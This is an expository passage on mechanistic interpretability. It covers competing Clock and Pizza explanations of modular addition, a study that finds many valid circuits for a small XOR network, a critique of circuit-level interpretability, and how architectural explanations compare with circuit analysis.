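McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

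A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use groups of similar numbers instead of groups with exactly the same remainder. One of the circles in the Pizza network has a frequency of 17, so each number is $17/59$ of a full turn from the next. Neighbours on this circle differ by 7, because $17 \times 7 = 119$, which is one more than twice 59. A neuron that responds most strongly when the answer is 20 therefore responds almost as strongly to 13 and 27. Neurons with other frequencies group the numbers differently, and together they single out the answer.

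How many frequencies does this take? McCracken and colleagues add up one cosine for each of $m$ randomly chosen frequencies. The correct answer then scores $m$. They prove that with probability at least $\rho$ it beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Five frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59 with a probability of 90 per cent and a lead of a tenth of $m$, and nine are enough if the modulus is a hundred times larger. Earlier studies found that networks with learned embeddings use three to seven.

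The proof assumes that each neuron's input is a simple wave, so McCracken and colleagues tested this assumption in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. Replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted waves usually did not reduce accuracy. Deeper layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula.

This account is compatible with the earlier one, because McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that fixed and learned attention lead to distinct circuits. They compared hundreds of circuits by the shapes that whole groups of neurons form.

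Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. The abstract version explains why such different networks need only a few frequencies. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in how the scores depend on the distance between the two inputs, and a description that omits it can't predict which sums are fragile. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses the older account, describing the standard transformer's solution as the Clock algorithm.

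McCracken and colleagues also found that an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency, or 29 frequencies when the modulus is 59. Adding either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful. They can say that a few frequencies are enough, but nobody has explained why either change makes training stop at a few.

### Many circuits for one network

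Clock and Pizza were mostly found in different networks. Several explanations might also fit the same network equally well, which would be more awkward. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and they trained it to compute "exclusive or".

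They first searched for circuits by trying to remove each possible combination of units and connections, keeping the cases where the remaining network still gave all the right answers. This produced 85 circuits. For each one, they then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

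They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways to compute "exclusive or":

- At least one input is on, and it is not the case that both are.
- Either the first input is on without the second, or the second is on without the first.

For each algorithm, they looked for groups of units that could represent its intermediate steps, then tested each candidate group by interchange intervention, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network between them.

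These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit with a connection that makes no difference counts twice, once with the connection and once without it. The same algorithm also counts as a different explanation if it is assigned to different units. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and the strictest causal test that Méloux and colleagues used could not distinguish between them.

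Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They can't say whether the problem is as bad in language models, where nobody could check every circuit.

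Choosing the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right in their experiments. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. The work on modular addition suggests also testing the scores an explanation predicts, because Clock and Pizza give the same answers but predict different scores. Fewer competing explanations remain when each must also predict scores, or errors after damage.

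### Does architecture have the same problem?

A proof that a network can't compute a function holds regardless of which of several circuits best describes what the network does instead. For example, a network with no hidden units can't compute "exclusive or" with any weights.

Architectural descriptions are not unique either, but often this is harmless. If we double every entry of an attention head's $W_Q$ and halve every entry of its $W_K$, the scores stay the same, so the head's behaviour can't be used to determine the "true" size of its queries. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in a layer as separate and additive, whereas the original transformer paper joins their results and multiplies them by one large matrix. These descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so they predict the same result for every experiment. The two algorithms for "exclusive or" are not equivalent in this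 way, because they name different intermediate steps.

The problem becomes serious when researchers use a motif to explain a network's success or tendency, because other motifs or the training data may produce the same result. In recall from the context, for example, either a second attention layer or a short convolution can link neighbouring tokens. Retraining alone can't show that the trained network uses the motif in the proposed way, so the explanation needs a circuit to support it. Any doubt about the circuit then applies to the explanation too.

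But doubt about which circuit to choose may not matter for explaining why fixed attention changes the algorithm. If ten circuits fit a network equally well and all of them multiply two inputs inside an attention head, a researcher can rely on that shared multiplication without choosing one circuit.

### The case against detailed mechanisms

Some critics doubt that detailed mechanisms are worth looking for. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large models are complex systems, so researchers should study them from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules. Because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, the article argues, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

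The essay also cites the poor record of mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits behind them.

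The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely try to explain a whole model at once. The Pizza algorithm takes only a few lines to describe, far less than a list of the network's weights, and it still predicts which sums will be fragile. Detailed analysis can also catch rare cases. Elhage and colleagues found unusual mistakes such as "keep in bay" by examining the weights closely, and a summary of average behaviour could easily have missed them.

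Criticism of the research's track record is harder to answer, since both of these examples come from very small models. Sharkey and colleagues want the research to continue, but agree that it is still far from meeting most of its practical goals. The Chinchilla result is a good reason to test any circuit on new formats before relying on it.

The essay also notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and concludes that how the components are organised matters more than the individual components. But a mechanistic explanation already has to include organisation. Residual connections are also a likely reason for this robustness, because they carry the output of earlier layers past the missing one.

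Studying networks at a coarser level can complement circuit analysis. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities, as physics does for gases. They expect it to support mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. In modular addition, for example, researchers know which designs lead to a few frequencies and what the network does with them, but not how training gets from the design to that computation. Such a theory could explain this step.

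### What each approach is good for

An explanation from architecture is most useful before training or for comparing many models. The factored form of an attention head applies to every transformer with ordinary attention, and anyone can derive it by hand. The Clock algorithm describes only some networks trained on one task, and even a small change in width or attention can make that description wrong.

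Retraining a model without a motif takes little compute for modular addition but a great deal for a frontier language model. Circuit analysis needs no retraining, but it can take months of skilled work, and the tools that extract features from every layer may have more parameters than the layers themselves. For an existing large model, circuit analysis is usually the only practical way to test an architectural explanation by examining the model's internals.

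The two approaches also suggest different remedies. If a model writes "keep in bay", a designer could add an MLP or a second attention layer, which would make it possible for the next model to avoid such mistakes, though it might still make them. Someone who has found the responsible head could weaken its effect on "bay" in the existing model, but if they changed only that head, "keep at bay" would also become less likely.
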